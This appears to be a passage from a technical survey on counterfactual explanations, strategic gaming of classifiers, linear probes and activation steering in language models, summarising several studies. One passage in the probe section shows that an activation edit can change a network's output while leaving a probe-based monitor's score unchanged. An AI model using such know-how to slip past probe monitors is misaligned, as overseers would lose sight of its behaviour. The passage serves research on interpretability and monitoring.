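The middle term means that raising training and activity together takes less effort than raising them separately, perhaps because people who are studying have more code to publish. The best response is to raise training by 0.5 and activity by 1. Average skill therefore rises by 0.5, although the classifier does not use training. Without the middle term, people would raise only their activity, and nobody's skill would change. To predict the effect on skill, the employer has to know how much effort the changes take as well as what causes skill.

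Miller and colleagues prove in their main theorem that a general method for designing classifiers that reward improvement would also solve a problem of causal inference. Suppose we know which variables have a direct causal link but not which way each link runs. To find the direction between A and B, we treat B as the outcome and let people change A freely but nothing else directly. Some classifier can then get people to change A in a way that raises B if A affects B, but none can if B affects A. A method that always finds such a classifier, or correctly reports that none exists, would therefore reveal the direction of every link. In the programming example, it would show whether activity produces skill or skill produces activity, which the employer's records cannot show.

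The proof assumes that wherever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. This is true of many models, but not if, for example, a feature makes the outcome more variable without changing its average. The theorem also doesn't rule out an employer rewarding improvement by luck. Miller and colleagues conclude only that attempts to reward improvement without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed.

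*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that it can be meaningless to classify an observed feature as causal or non-causal, because people often change it by changing something unobserved. For example, someone's GitHub activity may rise because they run a program that posts updates, or because they practise, which also makes them more skilled. The equation E = Y + V covers both cases, since practice would raise Y and therefore E, but the employer sees only that E has risen. Someone advised to "increase your GitHub activity" could do either, and only practising would improve their skill.

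### When many people follow the advice

Advice to raise E can also defeat itself. Suppose everyone raises their GitHub activity by an amount unrelated to their training or skill, with an average of 2 and a variance of 2. Activity is now a poorer guide to skill, because the variance of its error has grown from 1 to 3. When the employer retrains the model, the best predictor is

0.75C + 0.25E − 0.5.

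The applicant with C = −1 who raised E from −1 to 1 would have scored zero under the old rule, but scores −1 under the new rule, the same as before raising E.

If people get more training instead, their skill and activity rise with it, and the equations connecting the three stay the same. Retraining the classifier then gives the same weights, and the advice still works.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study this problem in general in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They call advice performatively valid if anyone who follows it and would then be accepted by the original model is also accepted by the retrained one, whatever the mixture of old and new data. They analyse the same three equations when only refused applicants act, each raising E just enough to reach the boundary. In the original data, half of the people with C = −1 and E = 1 were skilled. Someone who starts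 at C = E = −1 has only an 8% chance of being skilled, and raising E to 1 doesn't change this. Once such people are in the data, fewer than half of those with C = −1 and E = 1 are skilled, so the retrained model refuses everyone with that profile, including those who had it originally.

König, Fokkema and colleagues prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways. The first is by getting people to change effects of the outcome, as here. The second arises when the original decision, or the choice of advice, depended on an effect, and it can happen even if the advice is to change a cause.

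In one example, half of all applicants have a degree. Autonomy, which the employer cannot observe, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree only the qualified are. The model accepts people with a degree and GitHub activity, because 55% of them are qualified. It refuses people with neither, who all have autonomy below 0.55.

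If a refused applicant gets a degree, their record looks like any other graduate's, but their chance of being qualified is only 0.10/0.55, or about 18%. If such applicants make up a fifth of the graduates in the new data, the qualified share falls to about 48%, and the retrained model refuses all graduates.

Recommending a degree here would not meet a strict improvement target. The individual version of the improvement-focused method would use the 18% figure and reject the action if it required even a 50% chance of success. The version based on the causal graph would use only the fact that 55% of people with degrees are qualified, so it could recommend a degree. König, Fokkema and colleagues also prove that this second problem disappears if the background factors are drawn afresh before people reapply, or if the equations have certain common forms, including linear ones with additive noise.

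The researchers simulated retraining on five artificial datasets and on college admissions data, for which they assumed a causal graph and fitted linear equations. In the admissions data, acceptance rates among people who followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% after retraining. Rates for people who followed improvement-focused advice did not change in any of the six datasets. The researchers designed the simulations so that effects were easier to change than causes. The results therefore show how badly advice can fail when gaming is easy, but don't measure how often it fails in practice.

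An employer could promise to accept applicants who followed its old advice, even if its new model rejects them. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup call such a guarantee "a binding commitment to misclassification" if the advice does not improve the outcome.

### Estimating effects on the outcome from a table of data

Advice that improves outcomes requires knowing which features affect the outcome. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, try to estimate this directly from a table of features and outcomes, without a causal graph. They first rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The feature intervention effect is then the difference in the average outcome between setting the feature to +1 and setting it to −1 for everyone,

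E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)],

where E[…] means the average. They divide this by the standard deviation of the outcome. In the programming example, the effect is 1.41 for training and 0 for GitHub activity.

FADO is a neural network trained on artificial tables. Flaxman and colleagues generated the tables from 11 families of structural causal models, so they could calculate the true effects and train the network to predict them from each table alone. Given a new table, FADO estimates every feature's effect at once. It behaves as if it were averaging over the causal models that could have produced the table, giving more weight to those that were more common in training or fit the data better.

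This average approaches the right answer as the data grow only under certain assumptions, the most important being that all the models in the training families that fit the data equally well imply the same effects. Linear models with normally distributed noise generally break this assumption, as the programming example shows. Its data fit three models equally well: a chain from training to skill to activity, the reverse chain, and a model in which skill produces both training and activity. The effects of training and activity on skill are (1.41, 0) in the first model, (0, 1.63) in the second and (0, 0) in the third. Giving the three models equal weight produces estimates of 0.47 for training and 0.54 for activity, which wrongly ranks activity first however many applicants the employer has on record.

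The test results fit this. On artificial data with five features, the correlation between FADO's estimates and the true effects was 0.98 for linear models with non-normal noise, 0.79 for linear models with normal noise, and 0.83 when there were hidden common causes. In the two harder cases, FADO still did clearly better than ordinary regression weights (0.44 and 0.36) and SHAP (0.52 and 0.48), neither of which aims to estimate causal effects.

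FADO did badly in one test on real data. The data came from a marketing experiment in which a company randomly chose which customers to email and recorded who then visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column equal to the outcome plus noise, which is how E arises from Y in the programming example. Changing that column could not make anyone visit the website, but FADO estimated its effect at 1.03. FADO estimated the email's effect at −0.01, although the experiment had found an effect.

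FADO did better on the treatments in 124 other randomised trials, where its estimates correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. Flaxman and colleagues recommend it for ranking features and separating causes from non-causes, not for measuring effect sizes. The marketing test gives reason to doubt that FADO can even separate causes from non-causes when a feature is a close copy of the outcome. An employer could use FADO to pick features worth investigating, but should run an experiment before telling applicants what to change.

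### Whether people take counterfactual explanations as causal advice

Gaming matters less if people who read a counterfactual explanation understand that it concerns only the model. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people understand this by asking 93 participants to advise a friend called Tom on how to raise his salary. Of the nine factors in the experiment, some, such as education, plausibly affect salary. Others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from a high salary, and a few, such as owning an office plant, seem irrelevant.

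One group answered questions about the factors without hearing about any AI. A second learned that an AI system used the factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also got a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted a salary of £30,000 or more if Tom had had an office plant. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it.

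People who saw the explanations were more willing to recommend action than those in either of the other groups. The explanations had no significant effect for education and employment sector, which people were already willing to recommend. People who saw the explanations also did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than did people who had seen only the AI's prediction. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed beliefs about causes, not about associations.

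The effect was small (η² = .03, so differences between the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation), and Tešić and Hahn acknowledge that the experiment had too few participants. They repeated it with 271 people and found the same pattern. Half of these participants also saw a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it. Among people who saw the explanations, the note reduced readiness to recommend action to about the level of those who saw only the prediction.

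The experiments did not compare counterfactual explanations with any other kind. The explanations told people that each factor could change the AI's prediction by itself, which the other groups did not know. A list of weights might have had the same effect, so the results don't show that the counterfactual form was responsible. Recommendations also measure causal belief only indirectly, since someone might suggest an office plant because it is cheap and might help.

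The note worked, but its description of the explanations as being about correlations is only partly right. It would be more accurate to warn that changing the office plant entry does change the AI's prediction, but buying a plant may not change the salary.

### What European law asks of an explanation

The distinction also matters for the law on automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. European data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The assessment company had told her that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court had found this insufficient, and, as in the programming example, knowing that the weights are equal leaves much of the decision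 unexplained.

The Court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula alone is not enough, because it is not concise and intelligible. For credit profiling like this, the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also says that such information could be appropriate. Neither the judgment nor the press release requires a counterfactual explanation or mentions the smallest change or any distance function.

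This wording supports an interventional reading about the model. It concerns what the assessment would have been if the data had been different, which can be determined from the model alone. It does not cover what would happen if the customer changed her circumstances, or whether she would become more likely to pay her bills. The Court also says that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which supports the same reading.

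An expert appointed in the case listed date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might have gone into the score. If the customer learned that a different address would have got her the contract, she could challenge the use of her address, but she would have no reason to think that moving house would make her a more reliable customer.

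## Linear classifiers trained on the activations of neural networks

A linear probe is a linear classifier whose features are the activations of a neural network. To build one for sentiment, a researcher runs a language model on a few thousand restaurant reviews and records the thousands of numbers that one layer produces at the last word of each review. The researcher then trains the classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones. If it does well on new reviews, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the sentiment.

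A researcher with access to a network can overwrite its activations in the middle of a run, let the remaining layers compute from the new values, and observe the output. A bank cannot do the equivalent, which would be to raise its applicants' savings and see who then repays. Because the probe is not part of the network, the network's behaviour is a separate outcome, as repayment is for the bank. The experiment is easy to run, and anyone with the network can repeat it.

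### Three claims about a probe

Suppose a sentiment probe is right about 95% of new reviews. A researcher might conclude that:

1. Sentiment can be read from the activations.
2. Moving the activations far enough in a suitable direction changes the probe's answer.
3. Moving the activations in that direction changes what the network writes, for example by making it continue a complaint with praise.

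The first claim is an association, and the probe's accuracy on new reviews is good evidence for it. The second is about an intervention and is true by construction, because the probe is a fixed formula whose weights determine how its output responds to any change in its input. The third is also about an intervention, but the probe's formula doesn't describe the network's later layers, so testing it requires an experiment.

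Joshi and colleagues describe inferring the third claim from the first as confusing decodability with model use. Many probes can be equally accurate while pointing in different directions, and accuracy does not show which direction, if any, the network uses. They also warn against concluding too much from a successful edit. If honest answers in the researcher's examples are also more formal, a direction that appears to make the network more honest may be changing how formal its answers are.

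Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of neural networks to see how often papers overstate their evidence. They classified each claim's method and wording by Pearl's three kinds of question, and found that 53.5% of the claims were worded more strongly than the method supports. In 12.4%, the wording was two levels too strong, typically because a paper had trained a probe and reported that the model "encodes" something. The overstatement was no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

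These figures depend on reading "encodes" and "represents" strictly, as counterfactual claims, though many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can recover the information. Language models did most of the classifying, and their agreement with one another was moderate. When Joshi and colleagues excused claims that were too strong only because of conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47%. They state that the figures do not show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

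### One probe and four networks

The two-feature example shows how an accurate probe can mislead. Let x₁ and x₂ now be activations. The best probe has weights (1, 2), although x₂ is a suppressor variable. Suppose the rest of the network uses these activations only through a weighted sum with weights v. A shift d in the activations then changes the network's output by v·d.

The probe gives the case (−1.5, 0) a score of −1.5. The smallest Euclidean change that brings this score to zero is (0.3, 0.6), which is parallel to the probe's weights. The shift (1.5, 0), which follows the activation pattern, also brings it to zero. The effect of each shift on the output depends on v.

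| Network's weights v | Effect of (0.3, 0.6) on the output | Effect of (1.5, 0) on the output |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0 | 3 |
| (3, −2) | −0.3 | 4.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first network, the edit flips the probe's prediction and has no other effect. In the second, it moves the output the wrong way. All four networks could have the same activations on every text. They would then have the same best probe, so probing could not tell them apart.

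An edit can also change the network's output without changing the probe's score. In the first network, the shift (1.2, −0.6) raises the output by 3 and leaves the probe's score at −1.5, so someone using the probe to monitor the network would see no change.

The shift along the activation pattern raises the output in every network except the third, and there is a reason for this. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, uses the weights w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class means and Σ_W is the covariance within the classes. The covariance of all the data is Σ_W + p(1 − p)ΔμΔμᵀ, where p is the share of cases in the positive class. Multiplying the weights by it gives the activation pattern,

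(1 + p(1 − p) Δμᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ) Δμ.

The term in brackets is a positive number, so the pattern points along the difference between the class means, which is (3, 0) in the example. The Mahalanobis counterfactual moves a case along the same line.

If the output is v·x, its average differs between the two classes by v·Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the classes' mean activations. Adding Δμ to the activations changes the output by the same amount. So if a linear network's average output differs between positive and negative reviews, adding the mean difference must change its output in the matching direction. Adding the probe's weights is not guaranteed to do this. In the third network, the average output is the same for both classes, so adding the mean difference has no effect.

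Real networks are not linear after that layer, so this is only a reason to expect mean differences to work. Even in a linear network, the mean difference includes everything that differs between the two sets of texts. If the positive reviews are mostly of cafés, adding the mean difference to the activations may change what the network writes about cafés.

### Probe weights and mean differences in experiments

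Steering means editing a model's activations to change its behaviour. Marks and Tegmark (2023) made an influential early comparison of probes in *The Geometry of Truth*, using the LLaMA-2 language models and simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They found that directions based on mean differences classified statements about as accurately as other probes but had more influence on whether the model treated a statement as true.

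Marks and Tegmark's explanation of why logistic regression can miss the direction of truth fits the two-feature example. Suppose truth moves the activations along (1, 0), and some unrelated property of the statements moves them along (−2, 1). Because these directions are not at right angles, an accurate probe needs weights that differ from (1, 0) so that the unrelated property does not affect its score. The weights (1, 2) work, since 1 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = 0. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the mean difference as the direction of truth, and correct it with the inverse covariance only when classifying statements like those in the training data.

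Logistic regression and mean differences sometimes give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two methods in a Llama model and a Qwen model. For compassion, the cosine of the angle between the two directions averaged 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. The paper attributes the lower value in Qwen to greater overlap between honest and dishonest examples in that model.

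*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) also tests the directions in between. Sadeghi and Becker add a number λ to each variance in Σ_W before inverting the matrix. In the two-feature example, this gives weights proportional to (0.15 + λ, 0.30). With λ = 0 they are (1, 2), with λ = 0.15 they are (1, 1), and as λ grows they approach the mean difference, (1, 0). If v is (2, −1), a push of length 1 in these three directions changes the output by 0, 0.71 and 2, respectively.

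The test used LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with true and false answers to questions and with positive and negative Yelp reviews. A stronger push usually has a larger effect, whatever its direction, so the pushes were chosen to change each model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

In all six combinations of model and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detecting the property was. The best probes gave a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. For truthfulness, pushing along the best probe's weights shifted the model towards the true answer 21–64% as much as pushing along the mean difference.

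The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better than the mean difference. However, Sadeghi and Becker had trained the sentiment probes on different texts from those they steered. When the texts matched, the advantage of the in-between direction shrank in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models.

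They also pushed the models towards declining questions they could not answer. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, the mean difference raised the share of refusals by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. The probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it was clearly worse only in LLaMA. A random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

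Random directions are an important control because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a network. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) used them when steering models that judged whether answers were correct. Pushing activations one unit along the difference between the class means changed the log-odds of the verdict "correct" by 2.39 when the models replied yes or no. Random directions changed it by 0.0001, and directions computed from shuffled labels by 0.002. The same push along the difference between the class means changed the log-odds by 1.30 when the models replied with the letters A and B, and by only 0.46 when the letters swapped meanings. This suggests that part of the original effect was on the form of the reply rather than the judgement.

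Mean differences can also fail outright. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two perfectly from the fifth layer onwards, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Adding the mean difference between invented and real cases made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

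This could not happen in a linear network that refused invented cases more often than real ones. It may have happened here because Galeone and colleagues measured the difference at the last word of the question but added it while the model was writing its answer, when the same shift may have a different effect. A direction taken from the model's output weights, which favoured cautious opening words, reduced made-up answers to about 40%.

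The same model also tended to put formatting marks around data that should have been plain. A single direction from the output weights detected this tendency and, when added, removed it on every query. None of 100 random directions did so. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one does not predict whether steering works, as they had hoped it would, so they could find out only by trying it.

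Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that mean differences were among the best methods for detecting concepts in two Gemma models, but that prompting changed the models' behaviour more effectively than any method that edits activations. Steering is therefore more useful as a test of what the activations do than as the default way to control a model.

### The causal inner product

In the last layer of a language model, we can describe more exactly how a probe's weights relate to the direction that changes behaviour. The model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each possible next word, and a word's probability is proportional to e^(λ·γ). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ·(γ_queen − γ_king), so γ_queen − γ_king acts as the weights of a linear classifier that is already part of the network.

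Suppose the vocabulary has four words: king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), and their French translations roi (1, 1) and reine (2, 1). Changing a word from male to female adds (1, 0) to its vector, and translating it into French adds (1, 1). The weights for gender are therefore (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but it raises those of "roi" against "king" by the same amount, so it also makes French more likely. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1 without changing those of "roi" against "king".

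*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives a way to get from the first vector to the second using an inner product. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors into a number, and it determines which vectors are at right angles. The ordinary inner product has no special standing here, because one can stretch the word vectors in one direction and make a compensating change to the text vectors, which changes the angles between word vectors without altering any probability. The paper instead defines a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles.

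In practice, they multiply the weights for a concept by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. In the example, this matrix is [0.5, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25], and multiplying its inverse by (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which is parallel to (1, −1). This covariance is computed from the network's output weights and needs no texts, whereas activation patterns use the covariance of activations across a set of texts.

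The result rests on several assumptions:

- Each concept corresponds to pairs of single words, and all the pairs differ in the same direction.
- There are enough independent concepts to span the whole space.
- Independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that knowing a random word is French reveals nothing about its gender.

Even then, many inner products qualify, and Park, Choe and Veitch chose the simplest without a principle that singles it out.

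They tested the method on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, such as gender, verb tense and language. For all but one concept, the differences between paired words pointed in a common direction. After "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The log-odds of "King" against "king" stayed the same.

They also reported that unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles, but this is weak evidence because most pairs of vectors in spaces with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the same for categories of random words and for untrained word vectors. Even joy and sadness, which one would expect to be opposites, were nearly at right angles. The "queen" experiment is better evidence because it measured a change in what the model would write.

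*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness does not fit this framework, because no pair of words differs only in truthfulness. The theory also covers only the last layer, while most steering experiments edit the middle layers.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, treats steering as a search for the closest λ at which a probe reaches a chosen score. This makes the connection with counterfactual explanations almost exact. Under Euclidean distance, the closest λ lies in the direction of the probe's weights. The researchers instead measure distance by how much the probabilities of the next word change. For a small step, the direction is then again the probe's weights multiplied by the inverse covariance of the word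 vectors, except that the covariance now counts each word in proportion to its current probability.

In one test on Gemma-3-4B, they tried to change a verb such as "maintain" to "maintains". Partway through the edit, the Euclidean method gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to", while their method moved probability directly from one verb form to the other. They prove that their method changes unrelated content the least, provided that the concept can be separated from everything else in the output and the probe stays accurate on the activations the edit produces. Real probes often fail the second condition because those activations may be unlike any in the training data.

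### Counterfactual representations of texts

A researcher may want to know how a classifier would have treated a review if the food had been good, or a biography if its subject had been a woman. Rewriting every text to find out is slow, and it is not always clear what else should change. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) edits the activations instead of the text.

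They split a text's activations into a part that a linear probe could use to detect the concept and a part it could not. For a concept with two values, the first part lies along the difference between the mean activations for each value. They keep the second part and use linear regression to estimate the average first part among texts that have the new value and a similar second part. They then replace the original first part with this estimate.

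In the two-feature example, the mean difference lies along x₁, so x₂ stays the same. The average x₁ in the positive class for a given x₂ is 1.5 − 2x₂, so the case (−1.5, 0.3) becomes (0.9, 0.3). Adding the mean difference would give (1.5, 0.3) instead, because it preserves the 0.6 by which this case's x₁ exceeds the average for its class and its x₂. Lemberger and Saillenfest show that their result is the expected counterfactual in a structural causal model where the leftover variation in each class is independent. If the leftover variation is a lasting trait of the text, such as its style, one would want to preserve it.

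Editing the activations is a real intervention on the classifier that receives them, but it may not have the same effect as rewriting the text. Lemberger and Saillenfest tested this with texts that exist in both versions, using linear classifiers on the activations of the language model BERT.

The first test used artificial sentences about people's moods, in which a program had changed the person's gender or race. The classifier gave the edited activations and the rewritten sentence the same label about 83% of the time when its training data had no link between mood and these attributes. When the link was strong, this fell to 72% for gender and 74% for race.

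The method also gave inaccurate estimates of the size of some effects. In the unbiased gender test, rewriting the sentences changed the classifier's probabilities by 0.159 on average, while editing the activations changed them by 0.013. This is probably because rewriting a sentence also alters activations unrelated to gender, and the classifier responds to those. With the biased classifier, the method overestimated the effect, estimating it at 0.280, compared with 0.225 from rewriting the sentences.

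The second test used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect of the meal. The table shows how many stars, out of five, the predicted rating rose when that aspect changed from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Rewritten review | Edited activations |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The edited activations rank the four aspects correctly but overstate the effect of service by about half. They are less reliable for single reviews. The average error in the predicted effect was 0.71, compared with 0.81 for a simple method that finds another real review with the desired features, and 0.93 for random guesses. The simple method was slightly better at predicting whether each rating would become more or less likely.

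Lemberger and Saillenfest also applied the method to real biographies, using a classifier that predicted each person's occupation. It labelled some male interior designers as architects, but labelled them correctly when the researchers changed the gender in the activations. They had no fully reliable rewritten biographies for comparison, because swapping "he" for "she" leaves unchanged everything else in a biography that correlates with gender, such as career and interests, and it is debatable which of those a true counterfactual should change.
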